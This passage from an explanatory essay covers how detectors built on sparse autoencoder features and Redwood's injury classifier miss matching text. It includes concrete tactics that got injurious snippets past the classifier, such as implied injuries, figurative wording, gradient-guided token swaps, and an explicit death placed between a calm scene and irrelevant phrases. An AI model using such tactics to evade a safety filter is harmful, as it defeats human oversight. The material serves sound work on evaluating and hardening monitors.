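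This is partly because BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest in any given direction tend to resemble one another. Different datasets also occupy different regions, so each has its own group of similar sentences at the extreme. A clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most is therefore weak evidence that the neuron tracks that pattern in general.

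The top sentences were also unusual. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of the top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing these outliers didn't eliminate the illusion.

These were ordinary neurons. Researchers design SAEs to have each feature correspond to one concept, so an SAE feature's top examples should be more representative than a neuron's. Later studies give some idea of how much more.

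### Sampling the whole range of activations

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, split each feature's activating texts into ten equal groups by strength. They showed a person or a language model four texts from one group, plus an intruder that doesn't activate the feature, and asked which was the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers served as the human judges and were right 64% of the time on average across 105 features, and 78% for the strongest activations. Accuracy fell for weaker activations but stayed well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% at every activation strength.

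In a variant, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different strength group, and a language model had to find it. If the feature only marked whether a single concept was present, texts from different groups would look alike and the model would be right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when looking for a weakly activating text among strong ones, but only about 13% of the time when looking for a strong one among weak ones. One plausible reading is that strong examples share an obvious pattern, so a weak one stands out, while weak examples are too varied for a strong one to be noticeable.

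For a typical SAE feature, the top examples are related to the rest but noticeably clearer. However, all ten groups contain only texts that activate the feature, so even the weakest group contains no misses if any activation counts as a detection.

Judging the inactive inputs as well is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that checking one explanation of one vision neuron on a full dataset, with three raters per image, costs about $600 (*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, 2025). A small random sample costs less, but it may contain no examples of a rare concept.

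Their solution is importance sampling. An inexpensive image model guesses which images show the concept, and raters see an image with a probability roughly proportional to

| a(x) · c(x) |,

where a is the neuron's activation and c the guess, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating then gets a weight that corrects for how likely the image was to be chosen, so that the estimate still describes the whole dataset.

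This formula heavily favours hits, the images on which the neuron is active and the guessed concept is present. Suppose the neuron is either on or off, that it is active on 1% of images, and that the guessed concept is present in 1%. After rescaling, an active neuron or a present concept has a value of about 9.95, and an inactive neuron or an absent concept about −0.1. A hit then gets a weight of about 99, a suspected miss or false alarm about 1, and an image with neither about 0.01. Raters are therefore about 100 times as likely to see a given suspected miss as a given image with neither, but only about a hundredth as likely to see it as a given hit. This weighting is sensible for estimating a correlation, but an evaluator who wants misses should drop the hits and sample only from images on which the neuron is inactive and the concept is guessed to be present. Misses in which the guessing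 model also fails to detect the concept would remain hard to find.

Raters' mistakes are the other difficulty. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13%. At that rate, if a concept is present in 1% of images, one rater's "yes" raises the probability that an image contains it to only about 6%. Two "yes" ratings raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. The researchers computed this probability with Bayes' rule, starting from the cheap model's guess, instead of taking a majority vote. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), reports that sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13 and the Bayesian method reduces the ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they reduce the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40.

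The 2025 version compared five methods of explaining neurons on 200 neurons from two vision models. The best method's explanations had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons' activations, and the others had 0.12 to 0.16. Rater errors probably lowered all of these figures. Only the best method was designed to fit the whole range of activations. The researchers suspect that two methods based on language models did worse partly because they use only strongly activating images and so produce labels that are too specific. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways.

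### Agents that test where a feature stops

Another approach is to write new texts that test a proposed label. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a forum post on work from a research programme in autumn 2025, describe a language model agent that does this for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. It can run four kinds of test:

- positive tests, with texts that should activate the feature
- negative tests, with texts that shouldn't
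- contrastive pairs, which differ only in the element that the label names
- break tests, with unusual cases meant to refute the label

One feature, for example, seemed to be about videos. The agent wrote sentences about music videos, predicting that they would not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature tracks recorded evidence instead.

Positive tests, in which the agent writes a text that clearly fits the label, matter most for finding misses. If the feature stays inactive on such a text, either the feature has missed it or the label is too broad. Ranking by activation can't produce this result, because in a positive test the agent chooses the text for its content before knowing its activation.

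But the agent's labels scored no better than those of Delphi, a standard tool that writes labels from activating examples alone. The score measured how well another language model could use a label to predict activations. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%, while human experts averaged only 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring is partly to blame. Weaker activations, over 98% of the total, looked much noisier to them than the top ones, and a label that covers the weaker activations needs qualifications that are hard for the scoring model to apply. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on one test. The human label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

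The agent also rarely used its tools as intended. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times for a gain of two percentage points. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether boundary tests can find misses, since nobody rewarded the agent for finding any.

### Are the top examples easy cases?

The 2021 dispute was about searching with an internal variable and testing the results on a separate classifier. None of these studies measured whether the most strongly activating texts are easy cases for that classifier. The closest evidence is the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, in which people did best on the most strongly activating texts. That shows the texts are easy for people to recognise as belonging together, but they may not be easy for a classifier. The knife attack on Redwood's list, for instance, was obvious to a reader and still got past the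 classifier. The claim that maximisation yields easy cases is therefore still only a reasonable inference.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to take a large set of texts that people have labelled as violent, pick out those that activate a violence feature most strongly, and compare the classifier's miss rate on them with its miss rate on the whole set. Labelling the misses by kind would also show whether the high-activation texts leave out whole categories, such as accidents in which nobody attacks anyone.

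## Sparse autoencoder features that stay silent on matching text

In the 2021 dispute, Shlegeris suspected that a text can describe an injury without activating the model's latent for injuries. Researchers can test a version of this claim with SAE features by showing a language model some texts on which a feature is active, asking it for more texts of the same kind, and checking whether the feature is active on those too. Tian and colleagues did this for thousands of features. Most did well, but some clearly interpretable features missed most of the new texts.

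### How the sensitivity test works

The procedure for each feature has four steps:

1. *Collect examples.* The researchers run the model and its SAE on 2 million tokens of ordinary text and take 15 passages on which the feature is active, with ten tokens of context on either side. Ten of these are the strongest activations. The other five come from a random draw that favours stronger ones.
2. *Write imitations.* GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, sees the 15 passages with the activating tokens marked and writes ten new ones. Its instructions are to keep whatever the examples have in common and to vary only what they vary.
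3. *Test the feature.* The researchers run the ten new texts through the model and record whether the feature is active on each.
4. *Compute the score.* The share of new texts that activate the feature is its sensitivity.

Sensitivity in this sense is a kind of recall measured only on texts that imitate known activating examples, so a feature's recall on the concept in its label can be much lower.

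Tian and colleagues tested only features that had at least 15 examples and were still active on at least 90% of them after the researchers cut the examples down to short passages. For the main analysis, they sampled 10,000 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has about a million features, and 2,061 passed both filters. The results therefore describe fairly common features that don't need much context. Rare features and those that depend on long passages may well be less reliable, but the researchers didn't test them.

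### Interpretable features that miss

The researchers compared sensitivity with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a written label. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. So about 6% of the features that looked most understandable missed at least half of the texts written to match them.

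Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance doesn't explain this result. The average sensitivity for SAEs of this size is about 0.85. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.85 and the ten texts were independent, only about 13 features would score 0.5 or lower. The texts aren't fully independent, because the model writes all ten at once and may make the same mistake in several.

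One such mistake is to give the feature too little context. A feature's activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In about 30% of imitations, the token meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it. These imitations failed more often, but most still worked. Eight of the highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, three of them probably because the imitations began with the target words.

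The result also depends on whether the imitations resemble the examples. The researchers tested this on 102 texts. Raters saw each text next to several of a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the text came from. Of the 102 texts, 62 were imitations that had failed to activate a highly interpretable feature, 24 were real activating examples, and 16 were imitations written for some other feature. Raters called 79% of the failed imitations "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and called only one failed imitation unrelated. They rated all 16 imitations of other features as unrelated or weakly related.

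With only 24 real examples in the comparison, the true gap could be as large as 20 percentage points. But even a fairly large gap wouldn't change the main result much. For example, if a feature activates on five of ten imitations and one of the other five is a bad imitation, dropping the bad one raises the feature's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.56.

Tian and colleagues also checked that the model wasn't just copying, since copied text would make the test too easy. An imitation and an activating example shared a run of five or more tokens 3.1% of the time, slightly less often than two activating examples did (3.7%).

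### Wider SAEs have less sensitive features

Average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, or gain more features. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the average miss rate on imitations roughly doubled. The trend remained when the researchers reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix of common and rare ones. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs.

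The filters removed 51% of features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest, so the comparison is between the more robust half of one group and the most robust fifth of the other. The decline could easily be steeper if all features were included.

Wider SAEs contain more specific features, which makes them more attractive to someone who wants a detector for a particular concept, but each feature is on average less reliable. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in SAEs that allow more features to be active at once. This is consistent with absorption, which comes from training the SAE to use few features.

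### How absorption creates a blind spot

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the active features' directions to reconstruct the model's activations. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · (a measure of how much the features are active),

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the first term has a direct connection to the model's behaviour. The second is there because sparse features tend to be easier to interpret, and it can reward the wrong solution when one concept implies another.

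Some violent texts describe stabbings. An SAE could learn a violence feature and a stabbing feature, and activate both on these texts. Or it could add the violence direction to the stabbing feature's decoder and leave the violence feature inactive on stabbings. Both solutions reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, but the second uses one fewer active feature there.

| Per 100 texts | Separate features | Absorption |
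| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts that activate the violence feature | 25 | 20 |
| Texts that activate the stabbing feature | 5 | 5 |
| Total activations | 30 | 25 |
| Precision of the violence feature | 100% | 100% |
| Recall of the violence feature | 100% | 80% |

Many SAEs penalise the total strength of the activations instead of their number, and absorption still lowers the penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length √2. The stabbing feature then has a strength of about 1.41 on each stabbing text, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for the separate features. Per 100 texts, the total strength falls from 30 to about 27.

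In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect and demonstrated it with the same frequencies. They built artificial activations from four known features, one active 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE learned exactly the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the two independent features correctly.

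The violence feature in the example has a blind spot in the strict sense, because all its misses share a single concept. Reading its top-activating examples wouldn't reveal the problem, since all of them are violent. The misses are ordinary, easy texts about stabbings, which are among the most typical kinds of fictional violence. The feature misses them because stabbings are common enough to have their own feature. A search that holds the violence feature at a high value would find no stabbings.

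But absorption also makes the stabbing feature's decoder direction point partly the same way as the violence feature's. An evaluator could look for specific features that overlap with the general feature in this way, read texts on which one of them is active and the general feature isn't, and then repair the detector by flagging a text when either is active. Chanin and colleagues similarly suggest looking for mismatches between a feature's encoder and decoder, though they warn that such mismatches may have other causes.

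### The first-letter experiments

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their concept because they could check every answer automatically. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words, recorded its activations at each word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. Then they found the SAE feature most similar to each probe.

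In one SAE with about 16,000 features, this search found a feature that appeared to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

That second feature points only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the main feature is on other words, so it contributed about as much along that direction. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model's preference for the answer "S" dropped sharply. When they first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, setting the rest to zero made little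 difference. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from this feature.

This supports only part of what Shlegeris suspected. He thought the model might not represent a dropped baby as an injury at all. With "short", the model had the information, but in a feature where nobody would have looked for it. An inactive SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the concept.

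Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate as

number of absorbed words / number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

A word counts as absorbed only if every main feature for its letter is inactive and a single other feature, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This strict definition leaves out words on which the main feature is weakly active and words for which several other features together replace it, so the researchers consider the measured rate an underestimate. The test also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because after that the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it gives its answer.

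"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser SAEs, and low precision and high recall in less sparse ones. No SAE's features did as well as the probes.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which specific concepts collapse into one shared direction. Suppose a text mentions k kinds of fruit, each active feature costs λ, and α measures how far each kind differs from fruit in general. Using a separate feature for each kind costs λk. Using one fruit feature costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

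λ > α² k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and three kinds of fruit, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the point of collapse to within 15% in all 30 cases tested. The practical consequence also differs, because someone looking for a pear detector would find only a fruit feature, which would give false alarms on apples. That feature would still work as a fruit detector.

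### Attempts to reduce absorption

The best-known attempt to keep general features active on specific cases is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 65,536 features in nested groups. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. If a general feature in the first group were inactive on stabbings, that group's reconstruction would get worse, and a stabbing feature in a later group couldn't make up for it. A specific feature can still replace a general one in the same group.

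With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. The reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

Bussmann and colleagues also give an example with a more ordinary concept, from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on words for girls and women, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had features for Lily and Sue, as well as a general feature for female words without these gaps.

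However, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption therefore probably isn't the only reason features miss matching text, or else the first-letter test is a poor guide to absorption in other concepts. First letters have little in common with a concept like violence. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

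*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of SAE tests, includes another extension that counts partial absorption, in which the main feature is still active but too weakly. A detector that treats any activation as a detection still catches a partly absorbed text, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms could make the detector miss it.

*C²R* (2026) reports the lowest absorption among methods that reconstruct the activations well, but it excludes Matryoshka SAEs from that group. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested several SAE designs on artificial activations made by adding known feature directions together, and none recovered all the features. These failures can't be due to language models storing concepts in some more complicated way, since the activations didn't come from a language model.

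Small differences between designs may also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench tests and compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured only reconstruction. He left the absorption test out of the audit because it diagnoses a specific failure rather than measuring general quality. A drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is probably too big to be noise, but a difference of a few hundredths is less trustworthy.

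### Recall tests that start from a description

Most earlier recall tests begin with a written explanation of the feature. A language model either writes new texts that fit the explanation or picks fitting texts from a dataset, and the researcher counts how many activate the feature.

A wrong explanation can make a reliable feature look unreliable. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, labels as web development instructions. Texts written from this label didn't activate the feature at all. Texts written from a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. For another feature, the label was third-person singular verbs, but the feature activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

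Tian and colleagues left explanations out of their test for this reason. In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the 15 examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general. Leaving them out is the right choice for measuring the quality of a feature, but whether the fault is in the feature or the label matters less to someone who already uses the feature as a detector. If a company monitors harmful requests with a feature labelled "harmful requests", any harmful request that doesn't activate it is a miss, so a test based on the label is more relevant.

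Tian and colleagues also describe a method by Leo Gao and others that doesn't use explanations. It fits short word patterns with wildcards to a feature's activating examples, then searches a dataset for other texts that match. A pattern such as "stabbed * in the" would match many descriptions of stabbings. The method is easy to automate and needs no judgement from a language model, but it can only test a feature on wording close to what already activates it.

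A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) filtered a dataset for test cases instead of having a language model invent them. For each of four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated recall by checking how often the matching feature was active on the relevant snippets. They argue that a model inventing test cases may have blind spots that are hard to predict, while a model filtering a dataset only has to recognise the concept. The estimate of recall is representative if the dataset is.

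The Golden Gate Bridge, one of the four concepts, was mentioned too rarely in the 160,000 snippets to measure anything. At one mention in 50,000 snippets, for example, there would be about three mentions. For the other three concepts, the researchers found that the features didn't fully match the loose concepts assigned to them. There was some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic, but the researchers weren't sure that this explains all the gaps.

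### Kinds of text that imitation can't reach

The sensitivity test only measures whether a feature responds to texts like those it is already active on. If a violence feature is active on stabbings and shootings but never on accidents, none of its 15 examples will be an accident, and a model told to imitate the examples won't write one. The feature could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss every accident. If Shlegeris was right that a model might have something like 20 concepts of violence, a feature that responds to only three of them could pass the test. If all 20 are equally common and the feature detects 95% of texts showing any of its three, its sensitivity would be 0.95 but its recall on violence would be about 14%.

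The test can miss absorption in the same way. Once a stabbing feature has absorbed all the stabbings, the violence feature's examples no longer include any, so nothing in them prompts the model to write about stabbings. It may still do so by chance if the examples are varied enough. Sensitivity is therefore better at detecting scattered gaps within the kinds of text a feature covers than at detecting a kind it misses entirely.

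The choice of examples probably also raises the scores. Most of the 15 activate the feature strongly, and the imitations will tend to resemble those. A low score is still informative, because it means the feature fails even on texts modelled on its best examples, but a high score is much weaker evidence about recall.

The first-letter test doesn't have this limitation, because the researchers had a list of words and knew which ones began with S before looking at any feature. For violence, an evaluator could approximate such a list by writing down kinds of injury and collecting texts of each, but would miss any kind that nobody thought of. Filtering a dataset can find unexpected kinds if the judge recognises them as violence.

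### Small changes that alter features

In all of these tests, the texts that the feature misses were not designed to defeat it. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched for small changes to an input that alter which features are active. They found such changes in most of the settings they tried, and the underlying model's activations barely changed.

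To check that the model still represented the content, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations for four broad concepts, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a news headline is about business. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On the altered texts, their miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and four datasets. The information was mostly still present in the activations, as it was for the word "short".

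The researchers also tried harmless rewording, in which a language model replaced one word with a synonym. About 30% of a text's most active features changed, but none of the individual features they were tracking became inactive. The tracked features were the ones most strongly active on the original text, so the changes were presumably among weaker features. A test of whether a feature survives rewording therefore needs texts that activate it weakly, because the strongest examples will make it look more stable than it is.

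The probe results are coarse. A probe that still recognises a headline as business news doesn't show that the model's representation of a narrower concept, such as mergers, is intact, and many SAE features represent concepts about that narrow. But for a broad concept such as harmful requests, these results favour training a probe on the model's activations over relying on a single SAE feature. The first-letter results support this too, since the probes also outperformed the features there.

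## Paid writers attacking the injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood hired writers to describe injuries in ways that its classifier scored as harmless, then trained the classifier on what they wrote, a method known as adversarial training. Redwood relied on the writers to keep an injury in the text, because a search for low scores could otherwise succeed by removing it.

The writers' definition required the last sentence of a four-sentence snippet to introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or to reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Death and illness counted as injuries, and an injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

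### Writers without tools

In the first attack that Ziegler and colleagues tried, writers typed a snippet into a web page and could submit it if the classifier scored it below 5% and they believed that it described an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that the writers saw the score itself and not just a pass or fail. They could therefore tell whether an edit had brought them closer to the threshold.

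Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied writers, found that people with a creative writing background or the patience to keep trying did well. The writers' first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, all failed. Two kinds of text worked better. In one, the story establishes that somebody will be hurt unless something happens, and then it doesn't happen. In the other, the injury is explicit but described figuratively. Redwood's 2021 list of bad misses already had an example of each, in the gunshot wound that the reader has to infer and the knife attack with the strange verb.

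This attack produced 1,492 snippets for training. Other people then labelled them, and judged only 46% to be injurious.

### Machine paraphrases

Writing a snippet takes much longer than checking one, so Redwood next had GPT-3 paraphrase the writers' snippets, with instructions to change names and details but keep the key events, including any implied injury. The researchers discarded every paraphrase the classifier flagged and continued until they had 5 to 10 unflagged ones for each snippet, which people then labelled.

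| Attack | Training snippets | Judged injurious | Injurious snippets (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers alone | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Machine paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,630 |
| Writers with a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,040 |

The low rate for paraphrases is at least partly due to throwing away the flagged ones. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 paraphrases keep the injury, and that the classifier accepts 4 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20. Then only 4 of the 19 accepted paraphrases, or 21%, are injurious. So a paraphrase of an injurious text is probably injurious unless the classifier has accepted it. Some of the originals may also have been harmless, since labellers rejected about half of the writers' snippets.

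Paraphrasing nearly quadrupled the number of injurious snippets from the first attack and required about five labels for each. It probably added fewer new kinds of miss, because a paraphrase tends to keep the idea that fooled the classifier in the original.

Redwood also tried training a language model to attack the classifier. The researchers rewarded it for snippets on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, gave very different answers. A searcher can't tell from a disagreement alone which classifier is wrong. Redwood dropped the idea because the snippets were repetitive and the classifier that was wrong had often raised a false alarm instead of missing an injury. Shlegeris had discussed in 2021 how a second model could be used to find misses, and this was a small practical test of that approach.

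### The rewriting tool

For the third attack, writers edited a snippet with help from the classifier itself. The interface highlighted the tokens most likely to affect the score, measuring the influence of token i as

‖ ∂f / ∂eᵢ ‖,

where f is the classifier's output and eᵢ is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Clicking on a token opened a list of replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. A separate language model, trained to fill in blanks, proposed the candidates so that they would fit the sentence. Writers could also insert tokens or ignore the suggestions and type.

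The method is similar to GCG, but it searches for changes that lower the score instead of raising it. The gradient shows where a change might matter, and a language model keeps the replacements plausible. The writer notices when a replacement has removed the injury, which neither the gradient nor the language model can do.

In one rewrite that the researchers recorded step by step, a character expects to search through a hundred bodies. The classifier's score for the snippet fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. The writer's own edits raised the score twice along the way, to 11% and then to 7%, and more suggested replacements brought it back down. By then the wording had become quite odd, with the character "tearing around" among mummified bodies in a maze.

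At first, about 40% of the rewrites were clearly injurious. After Redwood showed the writers how labellers had judged their work, the share rose to about 70%.

### How much harder the classifier became to attack

Redwood trained four classifiers. The baseline was trained only on story data, and each later classifier added the snippets from one more attack. The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added. Every training set therefore had 166,210 snippets, so any improvement came from the snippets' content rather than their number.

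Writers then used the tool to attack the finished classifiers, starting from injurious snippets that were not in any classifier's training data. Each writer got a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. Brackets below show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Baseline | After all three attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per success, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
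| Minutes per success, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Misses on ordinary test text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False alarms on ordinary test text | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training thus roughly doubled the time a writer needed. The abstract in one online listing of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues still has "tripling" for attacks without the tool, but the published measurements give a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

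The tool made writers about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the final one. An early trial had suggested a tenfold speedup, but it involved only one writer, who succeeded just once in three and a half hours without the tool.

Even the slowest of these attacks is far faster than random reading. The baseline classifier missed two snippets in an ordinary test set of 100,033 and accepted about 73,000 harmless ones. Someone checking accepted snippets at random would have to read about 36,000 to find one miss, which takes 100 hours at ten seconds each. A writer with the tool needed 13 minutes. But the writers could use any continuation, including ones the story generator would almost never produce, so the misses they found aren't a sample of what a user of the filter would encounter.

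Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The two intermediate classifiers missed 2 and 3 of the 2,447 injurious snippets, and their false-alarm rates were 27.8% and 27.0%. The misses were too few to distinguish the four classifiers. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hopes, though he thought the lack of improvement on ordinary text was unsurprising in hindsight.

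Together, the four classifiers missed only four different snippets of ordinary text. The researchers considered just one of these clearly injurious, a remark implying that a character called Alex had died. The final classifier caught that snippet but missed one that the other three had caught, in which somebody tells Logan that he didn't look so good last time. The remark could mean that Logan had been hurt or that he had been drunk.

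### Did the repairs carry over?

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on rewrites that writers had aimed at the other three. Later classifiers missed fewer of these, and the final one caught most of the rewrites aimed at the earlier ones. Rewrites aimed at the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Most of the final classifier's remaining failures were therefore old ones that training hadn't fixed, and training doesn't seem to have added many new ones.

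This is useful evidence on whether fixing one blind spot opens another. Its main limitation is that the same pool of writers made all the rewrites with the same tool, so the test could provide little evidence about kinds of text they never thought of.

The remaining misses also seemed milder. A researcher rated ten rewrites per classifier from 1 (not injurious) to 10 (a specific injury of maximum severity), without knowing which classifier each one targeted. Ratings averaged somewhat lower for classifiers with more adversarial training. In the most severe of the ten rewrites against the baseline, a character who insists he is fine is told to look at his hand, since it's his only one. In the most severe of the ten against the final classifier, a dead woman meets her father in the afterlife, which implies that he died earlier.

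Ten snippets rated by one person are weak evidence. More importantly, the lower ratings could mean either that the classifier had stopped accepting blatant injuries or that the writers had stopped trying to get them accepted. Redwood's researchers, using the tool themselves with different ideas about what might work, found misses with direct and unambiguous injuries, which favours the second explanation.

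### The September 2022 reassessment

A few months later, Ziegler wrote under his forum username that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive and that the classifier wasn't robust (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*).

The most striking evidence was a new miss in which a man kneels beside a woman in a peaceful scene with flowers. The next sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continues with unrelated phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below its threshold of about 0.18%. A colleague found it with the tool in around 40 minutes, only about one and a half times the hired writers' average of 26 minutes for examples that were mostly far milder.

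The researchers had found a very similar snippet earlier, after about an hour, with the same garden scene and a man whose heart explodes. The two are too alike to count as independent discoveries, and finding the first may have helped the researchers find the second. But the trick worked with both wordings, which suggests a blind spot rather than a one-off error. An evaluator could check this by putting other explicit deaths between a calm opening and irrelevant phrases, and counting how many the classifier accepts.

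### Why the writers found borderline cases

dmz blames the instructions for the mildness of the writers' examples. Redwood had asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they naturally went to the edge of what counts as an injury.

Let s(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, and h(x) how clearly and severely the text describes an injury. The writers' task was to

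minimise s(x), subject to h(x) ≥ h₀,

where h₀ is the least that labellers would accept. Someone looking for the worst misses has a different task:

maximise h(x), subject to s(x) < t,

where t is the threshold. Both tasks accept the same texts but reward different ones. Suppose t is 5%, and a writer has one draft in which a man loses his leg, scoring 4%, and another that hints at an old bruise, scoring 0.5%. Under the first task the writer should submit the bruise. Under the second, the leg is better, and getting the score down further is pointless because the text is already a miss.

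The labels also suggest that many of the examples were borderline. Two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary test snippets and 10% of the adversarial ones. A search that pushes towards the edge of the concept therefore also gets less reliable labels.

Redwood's choice of threshold during training made things worse. Writers could submit any snippet that scored below 5%, but the finished filter flagged everything above roughly 0.2%, a threshold applied only in the final evaluation. A training snippet that scored 3% therefore counted as a success, although the finished filter would have rejected it.

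dmz suggests telling writers to maximise egregiousness and improving the tools for that purpose. This seems right, and an evaluator can do it without retraining anything. I would expect the number of misses to fall, because serious ones take longer to write, but a long list of hints at old injuries isn't very useful to someone deciding what to repair first.

### Too few updates, and a learned style

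dmz's next explanation is that Redwood retrained the classifier only once while writers were using the tool. Many writers found a simple tactic that worked and then used it again and again. If Redwood had retrained after every small batch, old tactics would have stopped working and the writers would have had to find new ones. For an evaluator, this means that the roughly 3,000 injurious rewrites may represent only a handful of blind spots, so counting kinds of miss is more informative than counting misses.

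In a follow-up analysis, the classifier labelled over 99% of the rewrites in a held-back validation set as harmless when the cut-off was 50%, which showed that it had learned little from the rewrites in its training data. According to dmz, labellers had judged 79% of the training rewrites to be injurious. The published paper gives 62% for the training set, 67% for the validation set and 84% for the final test set. The most likely reason for the gap between 79% and 62% is that labellers could answer "unsure", and Redwood treated those answers as injurious during training. The 84% isn't comparable with either figure, because labellers of the test set weren't given the "unsure" option, due to a misunderstanding with the labelling company.

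dmz attributes the poor fit to small models, which couldn't learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The classifier had 304 million parameters.

The classifier became twice as hard to attack, even though it had learned so little, because the filter's threshold was so low that a small rise in score was enough for it to catch a rewrite. If training raises a rewrite's score from 0.1% to 1%, the filter catches it, although that score still means a 99% chance that the rewrite is harmless.

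That fits dmz's suspicion about where much of the improvement came from. Rewrites made by swapping tokens often have recognisable features, such as the strange wording in the example with the bodies. The classifier may have become slightly more likely to flag text with those features without getting better at recognising injuries in other text. The false-alarm rate on ordinary text didn't rise, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the classifier having really learned to recognise implied injuries.

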